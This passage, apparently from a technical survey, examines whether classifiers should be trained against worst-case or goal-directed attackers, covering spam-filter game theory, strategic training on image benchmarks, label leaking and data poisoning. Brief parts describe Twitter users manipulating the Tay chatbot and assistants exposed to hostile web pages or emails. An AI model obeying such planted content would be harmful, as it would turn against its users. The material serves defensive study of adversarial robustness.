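"Not Hotdog" was a phone app that decided whether a photo showed a hot dog. Gilmer and colleagues found people on Twitter showing off its mistakes, which included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. These people had no preference about which mistake the app made, and they didn't need to alter pixels because they could photograph things until it got one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this a test set attack. Adversarial training makes such attacks easier when it lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

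Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, was a more damaging case. In 2016, Twitter users taught it to post racist messages. They caused a specific kind of failure, but presumably enjoyed it because it embarrassed Microsoft, so the game was close to zero-sum. Raff and colleagues mention Tay in their introduction but leave it out of their eight cases because they excluded attacks that relied only on human effort. They report finding no real poisoning attacks by outsiders with limited knowledge of the model, but this is less reassuring because that exclusion removed the best-known example of users sabotaging a model for the sake of it.

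A saboteur may also want the damage that an error causes. If he wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction, he might accept many different misreadings of the stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues point out that he could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every classifier. The car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway. Such a saboteur may well exist, but he has little reason to use the attack that worst-case training prevents.

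Red teams, the testers whom a defender asks to attack its own system, can be the attackers who come closest to purely maximising loss if they are paid for any failure they find. Other tests reward only certain failures. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked, so that seven detectors each gave them a phishing probability below 0.1. Four teams managed all 70 evasions. Contestants could not score by making a detector block an innocent page, so their goals were those of a phisher.

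Even an unrestricted red team doesn't do the damage that the loss is supposed to measure, because it reports failures to the defender and doesn't exploit them. Vassilev and colleagues say that the main reason to study attackers with full knowledge of a system is to test it against the worst case and to evaluate defences. A defender can do that without also choosing the model with the smallest worst-case loss. (Developers of language models also use artificial attackers during training, which is a separate matter.)

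The most awkward case for the critics is one in which attackers together cause the worst-case loss, though none of them is trying to maximise it. In the toy spam filter, suppose that spammers lower the spam scores of their own messages, a shop's rivals raise the scores of its order confirmations, and between them they reach all the mail. Together they do exactly what a single loss-maximiser would. Even if each attacker wants something specific, the defender therefore still needs to know that their goals don't add up to the worst case.

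### How common attacks have to be

Many inputs come from nobody hostile. Raff and colleagues give a simple formula for how common attacks must be before a robust model pays off. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy that robust training gives up, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on clean ones. If all errors are equally costly, the robust model is better when

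$$pA > z.$$

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy and still match it overall. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost 7.9 points, so attacks would have to make up more than 8.3% of its inputs for it to come out ahead. This generously assumes that attacks don't lower the robust model's accuracy. With the network's actual accuracy under attack, 45.8%, the share rises to about 15%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for a different robust classifier, where the break-even share was 7.1%.

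These figures, which make robust training look hard to justify, depend heavily on the assumption that an error under attack costs the same as an ordinary one. In Raff and colleagues' example, a bank can often recover money that it lent to an honest customer by mistake, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. If an error under attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the 8.3% falls to roughly 0.1%, or about one input in 1,100, so a defender can't ignore attackers merely because they are rare.

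### Where a defender can rule out a loss-maximiser

The safest cases are detectors of spam, phishing, malware and pirated video, provided that attackers can only alter their own material. The evidence about motives supports this, but the limit on access is a stronger reason. A malware author usually can't edit other people's programs, even if he wants to. The defender can build this limit into the perturbation set by allowing changes only to malicious inputs. In the toy spam filter, worst-case training with that restriction gives a threshold of −0.5, the right one for real spammers, without any assumption about what they want.

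This solution doesn't carry over to classifiers with many labels. If stickers can make a stop sign look like several other signs, the attacker can cause any of those errors, and the defender can predict which one only by knowing the attacker's goal. A defender may have grounds for guessing that goal when only a particular error would help the attacker, as when a camera must mistake a visitor for someone on the guest list. The grounds are much weaker on public roads, where an attacker might be a vandal.

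Developers of public chatbots and apps can't rule out attackers who want to maximise the system's loss, because people find its failures entertaining and can look for them with almost no effort. The risk is greater if the system learns from its users, as Tay did, although adversarial training doesn't fix that problem. An assistant that reads web pages or emails from strangers is exposed to people who want it to do something harmful and to people who want it to stop working. Operators of a service with rivals or political enemies should also expect some attackers who want it to fail, even if most only want money.

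## What happened when spam filters were trained against self-interested senders?

Spam filtering brought the general-sum view into machine learning. Between 2004 and 2012, researchers built filters that assumed the sender simply wants his mail delivered, and these usually did better on real mail than filters trained for the worst case. But the filters differed in more than the sender's assumed goal, so the better scores are weaker evidence against worst-case training than they appear.

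### Working backwards from the disguise

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave the two sides separate payoffs. The defender gains 1 for every message the filter classifies correctly, loses 1 for every spam message it delivers, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for every legitimate message it blocks. The spammer gains 20 when a spam message gets through. In the simplest version, he can only add words to his messages, and he loses 1 for each word he adds.

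The ordinary filter in their experiments is naive Bayes, which treats each word as separate evidence and adds it all up. With the penalty of 10, it blocks a message only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as not. The spammer's best reply is to add the most innocent-looking words until the total falls below that threshold, unless the drawbacks of adding them would outweigh what he stands to gain.

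The new filter reasons backwards from this reply. Let $A(x)$ be what the spammer sends when his original message is $x$. The probability that spam arrives in the form $x'$ is then

$$P_A(x'\mid \text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid \text{spam}),$$

so an innocent-looking message becomes suspicious if it is just what a cheap disguise would produce. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the penalty of 10, the errors were:

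| Filter and spammer | Spam delivered | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Naive Bayes, added words | 481 | 2 |
| New filter, added words | 93 | 0 |
| Naive Bayes, words replaced by synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| New filter, words replaced by synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The gain is very large, but the simulated spammer behaved exactly as the new filter assumed. He also knew every detail of the ordinary filter, an assumption that Lowd and Meek called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. Dalvi and colleagues didn't test a worst-case filter, so their experiment shows that planning for an attacker helps but not that worst-case training is too cautious.

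The new filter blocks less legitimate mail because it assumes that a rational spammer would disguise obvious spam, so a message that looks like obvious spam is probably legitimate. This inference is risky because some spammers may not bother with a disguise. Naive Bayes caught 387 of the unaltered spam messages, all of which the spammer could easily have disguised. By the formula above, the new filter gives each of them zero probability of being spam in its original form, so it would deliver all 387 to the inbox if a spammer sent them unchanged. The published results for the new filter cover only altered spam.

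Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter take turns adapting to each other, and the two never settled on fixed strategies. When the spammer used certain words as camouflage, the filter learned to treat them as suspicious. The spammer then stopped using them, and the filter went back to treating them as innocent. A Nash equilibrium would end this cycle, but Dalvi and colleagues thought it was generally too hard to compute because the number of possible strategies is doubly exponential in the number of words.

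### Two cost functions

Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, made the problem manageable by using smooth cost functions. Brückner and colleagues published the full version in 2012. Their filter gives a message $x_i$ the score $z_i=w\cdot \dot x_i$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $\dot x_i$ is the message after the sender has altered it. A positive score means spam. Let $y_i$ be 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. In the logistic version, with all $n$ messages weighted equally, the defender minimises

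$$\frac1n\sum_i\log\big(1+e^{-y_iz_i}\big)+\frac{\rho_f}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

and the sender minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_i\log\big(1+e^{z_i}\big)+\frac{\rho_s}{2n}\sum_i\|\dot x_i-x_i\|^2.$$

The first term in each line is the loss from the filter's decisions. The term with $\rho_f$ keeps the filter simple, and the term with $\rho_s$ penalizes the sender for altering messages. A single "sender" stands for everyone who sends mail, honest or not, and always wants low scores. The defender also wants low scores for legitimate mail.

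Even when sending spam, a loss-maximising sender would behave differently from a self-interested one. Suppose the filter gives a spam message a 1% probability of being spam. The self-interested sender gains almost nothing by disguising it further. A loss-maximising sender would keep editing the message even though it has already got through, because the defender's logarithmic loss keeps growing as the probability falls.

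In the Nash version, both sides move at once. An equilibrium may not exist, so Brückner and colleagues require convex, smooth objective functions and closed, bounded ranges of choices, which rules out the 0-1 loss. They also treat messages as points in a continuous space, although a real message either contains a word or doesn't. Because this lets the modeled sender make changes that a real sender couldn't, they expect the filter to be somewhat too defensive, but still less so than a worst-case filter.

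The equilibrium also needs to be unique, because if there are two and each side plays its part of a different one, both can end up with arbitrarily high costs. The 2009 paper claimed to prove uniqueness under certain conditions, but Kanzow, who joined for the 2012 version, found a mistake in the proof. The corrected theorem requires the two sides' losses to have the same curvature, and for the cost functions above it guarantees a single equilibrium if $\rho_f\rho_s\ge 1$. The smaller the sender's penalty for altering messages, the simpler the filter has to be. In practice, repeated runs still reached the same equilibrium when the product was a quarter of the required value, but at an eighth or a sixteenth some runs reached different ones or none at all.

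### When the filter moves first

Spammers can test a filter before they send anything. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, therefore let the defender commit first and the sender respond. This gives the defender a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with another one inside it, because judging each candidate filter requires solving the sender's problem to find the mail that filter would provoke. Even bilevel problems with linear objectives and constraints are NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

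Brückner and Scheffer get around this by letting the sender move a message anywhere in the feature space. His best reply is then to move it straight against the filter's weights, and one number per message describes how far. With the logistic costs above, the score after alteration satisfies

$$z_i=w\cdot x_i-\frac{\|w\|^2}{\rho_s}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}}.$$

The last fraction is the spam probability that the filter still assigns after the change. Messages that look like spam change a lot, while those that look legitimate hardly change. The inner problem has become one equation per message, which standard software can handle, though it may find only a local optimum.

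In a simpler variant, the sender's loss is just the score, so every message moves by the same amount. If the defender uses the loss of a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that leaves a margin between the classes, the result is a known method that requires a wider margin for spam than for legitimate mail. This is similar to lowering the threshold in the toy spam filter.

### Results on later mail

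Both papers used the same four collections of about 75,000 to 170,000 messages each: mail from an email provider, public mailing lists combined with trapped spam, the researchers' own mail, and the public benchmark TREC 2007. The researchers trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the oldest few thousand messages. They then tested it on the later mail, split into 20 consecutive blocks. They repeated this with 20 training samples and measured performance by the F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked messages that were spam.

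For each pair of filters, the table shows the number of statistically significant wins and losses in 80 comparisons, one for each of the 20 blocks in each of four collections. The invariant SVM is an existing worst-case method. The worst-case Stackelberg filter comes from Brückner and Scheffer's own game, with a sender that maximises the filter's loss.

| Filter | Against ordinary SVM | Against invariant SVM | Against worst-case Stackelberg |
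|---|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression (2012) | 57:8 | 57:5 | not tested |
| Nash SVM (2012) | 65:2 | 57:3 | not tested |
| Nash logistic regression (2011) | 72:0 | 40:6 | 57:2 |
| Stackelberg, logistic sender (2011) | 69:6 | 30:18 | 48:9 |
| Stackelberg, linear sender (2011) | 54:6 | 23:20 | 46:17 |

The filters built for self-interested senders won every comparison in the table, though the linear one barely beat the invariant SVM. Who moved first made little difference, as the logistic Stackelberg filter beat the Nash filter 16 times and lost 14. All the filters did about equally well on TREC 2007, presumably because it covers only a few months and the spam had little time to change.

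The lopsided 2012 results against the invariant SVM are weaker evidence that worst-case training is too cautious than they look. That baseline assumes a sender who can delete up to 25 words from each spam message but can't add words or alter legitimate mail. The Nash sender can delete words, add them and alter legitimate mail. On the provider's mail, the sender in Nash logistic regression added an average of 22.5 words to each spam message and deleted 31.2. So the Nash filters may have won because they were trained on more accurate assumptions about what spammers can do, rather than about what spammers want. A sender who tries to maximise the filter's loss, but can alter only spam, already has nearly the same goal as a spammer. The baseline was also weak, since it lost to the ordinary SVM by 20 to 30.

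The worst-case Stackelberg filter makes a fairer comparison because its sender can alter the same messages and differs only in his goal. The logistic Stackelberg filter beat it 48 to 9, which suggests that the assumed goal matters. But Brückner and Scheffer's simplification doesn't work for a loss-maximising sender, so they had to solve the problem another way. The resulting worst-case filter lost to the invariant SVM 10 to 39, so it may not have been a good example of worst-case training.

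Tuning also seems to have mattered a great deal. Ordinary logistic regression beat the ordinary SVM 44 to 6 in the 2011 paper and lost to it 2 to 40 in the 2012 paper, on the same four collections and with the same number of training messages. Neither filter models the sender. If their ranking can reverse like this, a result such as 30 to 18 is weak evidence that one filter is better than another.

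### Guessing what the sender pays

Nobody observed how much real spammers lost by altering their messages. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate $\rho_s$ by checking which value worked best on slightly newer mail held back from training. The choice made almost no difference on that mail, although it mattered on the later test mail. They concluded that the value is hard to estimate without knowing more about the sender, and fixed it at 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash SVM. The 2011 paper tuned its filters by cross-validation within the old training mail, which can't show how spammers will respond to a new filter.

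The choice of $\rho_s$ has a large effect on the predicted attack. In the logistic Stackelberg game, a sender with $\rho_s=4$ adds about 15 words to each spam message and deletes about 18, while one with $\rho_s=1024$ changes fewer than two words in total. Legitimate messages change by only about three words each when $\rho_s=4$ and not at all when $\rho_s=1024$. Neither paper counts wins separately for different values of $\rho_s$, so it isn't clear how wrong the guess of $\rho_s$ could be before the advantage over worst-case training disappears.

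Win counts also don't measure the size of the gain. Brückner and colleagues report sizes for a different test, which compared Nash logistic regression with ordinary logistic regression against a simulated sender. On the provider's mail, the Nash filter raised the F-measure from 0.912 to 0.925 if the sender played his equilibrium strategy, but lowered it from 0.957 to 0.924 if he changed nothing. If we treat these scores as averages, the sender would have to adapt about 70% of the time for the Nash filter to do as well as the ordinary one. On the mailing lists, he would have to adapt about 14% of the time, because the Nash filter gained 0.018 against an adapting sender and lost 0.003 against a passive one.

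The main experiments used real spam, but its senders were not responding to these particular filters, so a filter that copes well with ordinary changes in mail would also have done well. The models were all small and linear, and their lead over ordinary filters shrank as the training set grew from 50 to 3,200 messages. One of the algorithms took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the same approach helps deep networks, which Ehrenberg and colleagues tested much later.

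### A nonzero-sum game with a zero-sum solution

Sometimes the attacker has his own goal and the worst-case strategy is still the right one. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study a defender who must decide whether a user is an attacker. An attacker who chooses the behaviour $v$ gets a reward $R(v)$ and pays a penalty $c_d$ if caught. The defender's loss is whatever the attacker gains, plus the cost of false alarms about normal users:

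$$U^A=R(v)-c_d\,\mathbb 1[\text{caught}],\qquad U^D=-U^A-F(c),$$

where $F(c)$ is the cost of false alarms from the classifier $c$.

As in Yasodharan and Loiseau's testing game, false alarms keep the payoffs from summing to zero, but the attacker can't influence them. Subtracting $F(c)$ from his losses, as if he profited from false alarms, makes the game zero-sum. This doesn't change how he ranks attacks against any given classifier, and both players keep the same best responses. The defender's equilibrium strategy therefore also maximises the defender's guaranteed payoff, and linear programming can find it. Dritsoula and colleagues criticise earlier work for its pessimistic worst-case assumption, but that assumption leads to the right defence in their own game.

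The solution still depends on what the attacker wants. The defender ranks behaviours by how much they would earn an attacker, and flags everything above a threshold. Usually the threshold has to be random, since an attacker could stay just below a fixed one. The randomness makes the attacker indifferent between the attacks he uses. If one attack earns 3 more than another and the penalty for getting caught is 10, the defender has to catch the first 30 percentage points more often. The attacker mostly imitates normal users, but only in the behaviours that earn him the most.

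Dritsoula and colleagues say that ordinary spam filtering falls outside their model, because a blocked message earns the spammer nothing, whereas their attacker keeps his reward even if caught. Malicious apps fit better, since they can make money before a store removes them. The same subtraction would make spam filtering a zero-sum game if every delivered message hurt the recipient exactly as much as it benefited the sender, and if disguising a message didn't reduce the sender's payoff. In Dalvi's and Brückner's filters, each alteration lowers the sender's payoff without raising the defender's, so the games can't be reduced to zero-sum ones in this way.

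The equivalence can also fail within the model. An attack may do the defender more or less harm than it earns the attacker, because catching the attacker doesn't undo the harm. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that their method still finds the equilibrium in this case. But the equilibrium strategy may no longer be the defender's worst-case strategy. An attack that does enormous damage and earns almost nothing could dominate a worst-case calculation, even though a self-interested attacker would never choose it.

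## How much accuracy is gained by training image classifiers against the attacker's actual goal?

Deep networks are a harder test than spam filters because adversarial training lowers their accuracy on unaltered images so much. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested image classifiers in a 2025 paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In their clearest result, a network trained against the attacker's actual goal classified 76.6% of images correctly under attack, compared with 68.6% for an adversarially trained network. It was also 10.8 percentage points more accurate on unaltered images. But the gain on unaltered images disappears for some other attackers, and part of the gain under attack may come from a quirk of the simulated attack.

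### A set of possible attackers

The method, strategic training, describes the attacker's goal by the utility table $u(y,\hat y)$ introduced earlier. Ehrenberg and colleagues let the entries range from 0 to 1 and require $u(y,y)=0$, so the attacker gains nothing from a correct answer. Defenders rarely know the whole table, so they work with a set $U$ of tables that they consider possible. They look for the parameters that solve

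$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{u\in U}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,\,x+\delta_u,\,y)\big],$$

where $\delta_u$ is the best allowed change for an attacker with the table $u$. In adversarial training the maximum runs over changes to the picture, and here it runs over motives. Each possible attacker picks the change that suits it, and the defender prepares for the attacker whose choice does the most damage.

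If $U$ contains every table, the result is adversarial training again, because $U$ then includes the loss-maximising attacker, and no other attacker can cause more errors. (This is exact for the 0-1 loss. With cross-entropy it depends on which wrong label the attacker picks when several are within reach.)

At the other extreme, $U$ contains a single table and the defender knows exactly what the attacker wants. Removing tables from $U$ cannot raise the smallest achievable value of the objective, because the maximum for each model is then taken over fewer attackers. Theory doesn't determine how far the value falls, so the drop has to be measured in experiments.

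### The algorithm

The training loop is the same as in adversarial training, with a different attack inside it. For a picture with true label $y$, the defender looks up row $y$ of the table and runs projected gradient descent to raise the network's scores for the labels that the attacker values. If the attacker values only one label $t$, each step is

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{k}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{k},t))\big).$$

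The formula uses the loss for the target $t$ instead of the true label, with a minus sign because the attacker wants the network to assign $t$ a high probability. The defender then trains on the altered picture with its true label, as before.

When $U$ contains many tables, the defender also has to find the worst one, but two kinds of attacker require no search. A semantic attacker wants a picture mistaken for something in the same category, such as a cat for a dog, while an anti-semantic attacker wants it mistaken for something in another category, such as a cat for a truck. The defender may not know which labels within the category a semantic attacker values, but the table that gives 1 to every wrong label in the category and 0 to everything outside it dominates all the others. If any semantic attacker can get a label it wants, an attacker with this table can get it too. Training against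 this table therefore covers every table in the set, and the same reasoning works for anti-semantic attackers.

No table dominates if each attacker has exactly one target per true label and the defender doesn't know the targets. CIFAR-10 has ten true labels with nine possible targets each, which makes $9^{10}$ tables, or about 3.5 billion. But the attack on cat pictures depends only on the cat row, so the defender can look for the worst target one row at a time, comparing just 90 pairs of true label and target.

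An attacker who wants every picture in a class to get the same wrong label is less dangerous than one who accepts any wrong label, even if the defender doesn't know which label the attacker wants. Suppose allowed changes can make the network classify 30 of 100 cat pictures as dogs, a different 30 as frogs and another 30 as deer. A loss-maximising attacker chooses the easiest label for each picture and causes 90 errors, while an attacker who wants only one of these labels causes 30, whichever one it is.

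### Slack and cost on CIFAR-10

Ehrenberg and colleagues used CIFAR-10, the GTSRB road signs, and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The limit on pixel changes was again 8, and the evaluation attack took 20 gradient steps. The figures below are for ResNet18, a common 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10. The attacker had a random target for each true label, and the defender using strategic training knew these targets.

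| | Adversarial training | Strategic training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 79.8% | 90.6% |
| Strategic accuracy | 68.6% | 76.6% |

When the attacker wanted any error at all, the adversarially trained network was right 45.5% of the time. A defender who used this figure as a forecast would expect errors on 54.5% of attacked pictures, but the single-target attacker caused errors on only 31.4%, so the forecast was about 23 points too pessimistic. Strategic training reduced the errors to 23.4%, about 8 points lower than worst-case training. As in the toy spam filter, roughly three quarters of the total gap comes from the pessimistic forecast, which is harmless, and a quarter comes from choosing the wrong model.

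These numbers are approximate. The 45.5% measures how one network did under one imperfect attack. It isn't the min-max value, since another network might have a smaller worst-case loss. The strategic accuracies also come from imperfect searches, so the true slack could be larger or smaller than 23 points. The accuracy lost to worst-case training could be more than 8 points, since nobody knows whether strategic training found the best network for this attacker.

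The baseline also varies between tables in the same paper. In another table, the adversarially trained network has 81.7% clean accuracy and 48.0% adversarial accuracy, each about two points higher than before. An 8-point difference is much larger than this variation, but a difference of one or two points could easily be noise.

Strategic training improves on adversarial training more in clean accuracy than in accuracy under attack. Ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 93.1%, which adversarial training lowered by 13.3 points and strategic training by 2.5. The smaller drop makes it much easier to justify training against rare attacks. By the break-even calculation used earlier for Mądry and colleagues' network, attacks would have to make up about 16% of inputs before the adversarially trained network did better overall than the ordinary one, compared with about 3% for the strategically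 trained network.

These results are close to the best case for strategic training, because the defender knew the attacker's target for all ten labels. Training for the wrong attacker can lower accuracy by much more than 8 points.

### Where clean accuracy did not improve

Against semantic attackers on CIFAR-10, strategic training had a clean accuracy of 78.9% and adversarial training 79.8%. This difference is smaller than the variation between the paper's baselines, so the two methods did about equally well.

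The number of errors that the defender can ignore doesn't explain this. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. If these are the categories, a semantic attacker wants an animal to be labeled as one of the five other animals, or a vehicle as one of the three other vehicles. On average, that is 4.2 of the nine wrong labels. More than half of the wrong labels are therefore useless to the attacker, yet leaving them out of the training didn't improve clean accuracy.

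A more likely explanation is that the remaining confusions are the difficult ones. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that the classes in each data set it studied fall into groups whose members are easily confused under attack. The relative robustness of the classes was much the same across different attacks and defences, which suggests that it depends mostly on the data. If similar animals are hard to tell apart under attack but a cat is fairly easy to tell from a truck, a network that has to resist the first kind of confusion may resist the second with little extra difficulty. This possibility was raised at the start as an objection to the whole criticism of worst-case training, and it seems to be roughly true for semantic attackers.

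Random single targets are different because they leave out eight of the nine wrong labels, including most of the similar ones. On average, slightly more than half of the targets would also fall in the other category. Ehrenberg and colleagues conclude that the gains depend on how the attacker's incentives relate to the structure of the classification task. So a defender benefits from knowing that the attacker has a narrow goal only if that goal excludes errors that are hard to prevent.

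The gain in clean accuracy also disappeared on CIFAR-100, where ResNet18 reached 53.9% after strategic training and 55.5% after adversarial training. Another result on this data set is stranger, and is easier to understand after looking at attacks that help the defender.

### Attacks that correct errors

In another experiment, Ehrenberg and colleagues give the attacker a ranking of labels, and the attacker tries to make the network output the highest-ranked label possible. They point out that such an attack can correct an error. For example, if the network classifies a picture of a cat as a dog and the attacker prefers "cat", the attacker alters the picture until the network classifies it correctly.

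The example conflicts with the paper's condition that $u(y,y)=0$. An attacker prefers "cat" for a picture of a cat only if $u(\text{cat},\text{cat})>u(\text{cat},\text{dog})$. Since no entry is below 0, $u(\text{cat},\text{cat})$ would have to be positive. Under the paper's condition, an attacker never has a reason to turn a wrong answer into the right one. The proof that a goal-directed attack can't reduce the lowest achievable error depends on this condition, so it doesn't cover attackers who sometimes want the right answer.

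Such people are common outside image classification. A creditworthy person whom a bank's model would reject wants to be approved, just as a fraudster does, but should be. Strategic classification studies people like these, who alter their own data to get a favourable decision. In their work on spam filters, Brückner and colleagues also used a single sender to represent both honest and dishonest mail.

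In the toy spam filter, suppose every sender, honest or not, lowers a message's score by up to 1 whenever this gets the message delivered. The defender can cancel the effect by lowering the threshold from 0 to −1. The filter then delivers exactly the messages that originally scored below 0, so the error is 0.023, the same as if nobody altered anything. With this threshold, the filter is more accurate when senders alter their mail. If they stopped, the error would rise to 0.080 because the filter would block 15.9% of legitimate mail.

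*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) cites a general version of this result: in the standard model, the best achievable accuracy is the same whether or not people respond to the classifier. It also cites a claim that responses can only lower the accuracy of a given classifier, but the filter with a threshold of −1 is a counterexample.

The paper itself shows that the best achievable accuracy can be higher than when people don't alter their data, if the defender keeps them partly uncertain about which classifier is in use. The defender privately chooses one classifier, then announces several that include it. People are cautious, so they alter their data only if the result would pass under all the announced classifiers.

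An invented example shows how this helps. A firm has three job applicants, each with two scores. Their first scores are all −0.1, and their second scores are −1, 0 and 1. Only the middle applicant is suitable. A linear classifier draws a straight line between acceptance and rejection, and no line separates the middle applicant from both of the others, so it can classify at most two of them correctly. The firm announces that it will use one of three rules, which require a first score of at least 0, a second score of at least −0.2 or a second score of at most 0.2. It intends to use the first rule but doesn't tell the applicants, so they must satisfy all three to be sure of passing. They can move their scores by a total distance of up to 0.3. The middle applicant satisfies all three rules by raising the first score by 0.1, and passes. The others would also have to change their second score by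 0.8, so they don't try and they fail, which means the firm classifies all three applicants correctly.

Responses like these can help only up to a limit. The applicants respond based on their scores alone, so the response and the classifier together form another rule for labelling the original scores. That rule may be better than any linear classifier, but not better than the best possible classifier of any kind. The limit doesn't apply if whoever alters the input also uses the true label, as the simulated attacker in strategic training does.

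### More accurate under attack than without one

After strategic training, ResNet18 correctly classified 53.9% of clean CIFAR-100 pictures and 76.4% of attacked ones. In another pair of CIFAR-100 results in the paper, the attack also raised accuracy by more than 20 points, from 40.7% to 61.7%.

An attacker who responds exactly as the theory assumes can't raise strategic accuracy above clean accuracy. If an allowed change gets the label the attacker wants, the result is an error, because the attacker gains nothing from the correct label. If no change works, the attacker has no reason to alter the picture, and the network's answer stays the same. Yet the ResNet18 figures imply that at least 22.5% of all test pictures, about half of the network's clean errors, changed from wrong to right under attack.

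The simulated attack must therefore have altered pictures without producing the intended label. In at least one of Ehrenberg and colleagues' experiments, a failed attack leaves its changes on the picture, and judging by the numbers, the same seems to have happened with CIFAR-100.

These leftover changes may reveal the true label, though this explanation is an inference from the published figures, not a finding of the paper. The attack uses the true label to choose a target. If it always pushes dogs, and only dogs, towards "ship", a picture with faint traces of a ship must be a dog. A network trained on thousands of such pictures could learn to infer the label from these traces.

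With random targets, the traces would contain a lot of information. Suppose each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 gets one target at random from the other 99 labels. Some labels will be chosen more than once, so on average only about 63 different labels will be targets. A network that used only the traces to identify the target could then classify about 63% of pictures correctly. This is higher than ResNet18's 53.9% accuracy on clean pictures, and a network could combine both sources of information, so 76.4% is not implausible.

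*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported a similar effect and named it label leaking. Networks trained on an attack that takes a single gradient step away from the true label could become more accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The paper concluded that the attack inadvertently adds information about the true label to the picture, and therefore advised against evaluating robustness with single-step attacks that depend on the true label.

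Poisoning experiments show that networks readily learn from traces of this size. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) studies changes of up to 8 in 255 per pixel, the same limit Ehrenberg and colleagues used. When every training image in a class has the same change, networks seem to learn the change instead of the image's content, and then do badly on clean images.

The closest parallel is in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), where all training pictures of a class are pushed towards one fixed target, as in strategic training with single targets. A network trained on dogs pushed towards "cat", but correctly labelled "dog", later labelled clean cats as dogs because it had learned to associate cat features with that label. The parallel isn't perfect, because the poisoning changes were fixed in advance, whereas strategic training recomputes them against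 the current network. A network that learns to recognise the changes will therefore face new ones in the next round.

A defender can deliberately make attacks reveal the true label. *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020) adds decoy classes to a network and trains it so that attacks aimed at any error produce the decoy class that corresponds to the true label. The defender then reads the true label from the decoy. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under most attacks designed to keep their changes small was higher than the 84.3% on clean pictures. But an attacker who knows about the decoys can aim for a different class.

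Another possible explanation is that training on one-step attacks changes the gradient around a picture so much that a step meant to raise the loss can lower it. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) argues this, having observed accuracy above the clean level even when the attack didn't use the true label. If so, the pictures contain no hidden information, and the attack is just bad at finding errors. This explanation fits the CIFAR-100 results less well, because the attack in that evaluation took 20 steps and computed a new gradient at each one, but it can't be ruled out.

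The best way to decide between these explanations is to swap the traces, by pushing a picture of a dog towards the target assigned to another class, say trains. If the network uses traces to classify pictures, it should often label this one "train". If the gradients are just misleading, there's no reason to expect "train" more than any other wrong label. An easier check uses only clean pictures and the existing network. If the target for dogs is "ship", a network that uses traces should mislabel clean ships as dogs unusually often, just as the poisoned network mislabelled cats.

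An experimenter could test how much failed attacks matter by restoring the original picture whenever an attack misses its target and measuring accuracy again. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, this strategic accuracy would lie between 30.3% and 53.9%. The upper limit is the clean accuracy. The lower limit assumes that every error under attack comes from a successful attack and that the classifier labeled all of those pictures correctly before the attack.

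The same problem may affect the main result on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack (76.6%) is lower than clean accuracy (90.6%) there, but a leak could still have raised it. By the same calculation as before, a network that used only the leaked targets could be right about 65% of the time. The adversarially trained network never trained on these traces and couldn't have learned to use them, so some of its 8-point deficit might come from the leak. If failed attacks left the pictures unchanged, strategic accuracy could be anywhere from 67.2% to 90.6% for the strategically trained network and from 48.4% to 79.8% for the adversarially trained one. These ranges overlap, so the published averages don't show which network would do better against an exact attacker, although the strategically trained one is more likely to because its range is higher.

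The gain in clean accuracy is more reliable, because unaltered pictures carry no traces, but a leak could still help explain it. A network that can recognise dogs by their traces has less need to become robust to changes in the picture, and it may have kept its high clean accuracy for this reason. It would then be accurate on clean pictures and on pictures with the expected traces, but weak against an attacker who hides the traces or changes targets, so the 76.6% would overstate its robustness.

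A leak can be real, since actual attackers may also send pictures on which their attack has failed. A thief who holds a printed photo up to a phone's camera, for example, doesn't know beforehand whether it will work. But the framework assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Such an attacker could see that the attack would fail and would have no reason to send the altered picture.

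### Later work

No one seems to have independently replicated these experiments yet. A paper by Hikri and Rosenfeld, which shares an author with the original paper, mentions the original only in passing as a link between strategic and adversarial training. Its experiments concern people who alter their own data, not image classifiers.

Another paper from 2026 does suggest that strategic training might be able to gain more than 8 points. In adversarial training, the defender updates the network as if the altered pictures were fixed, even though the attacker will respond differently to the new network. Danskin's theorem justifies this in the ideal case. The attacker has already made the defender's loss as large as possible, so small adjustments to the attack barely change it. But a goal-directed attacker maximises something else, and when its attack shifts, the defender's loss can shift considerably.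 The full effect of a change in the parameters is

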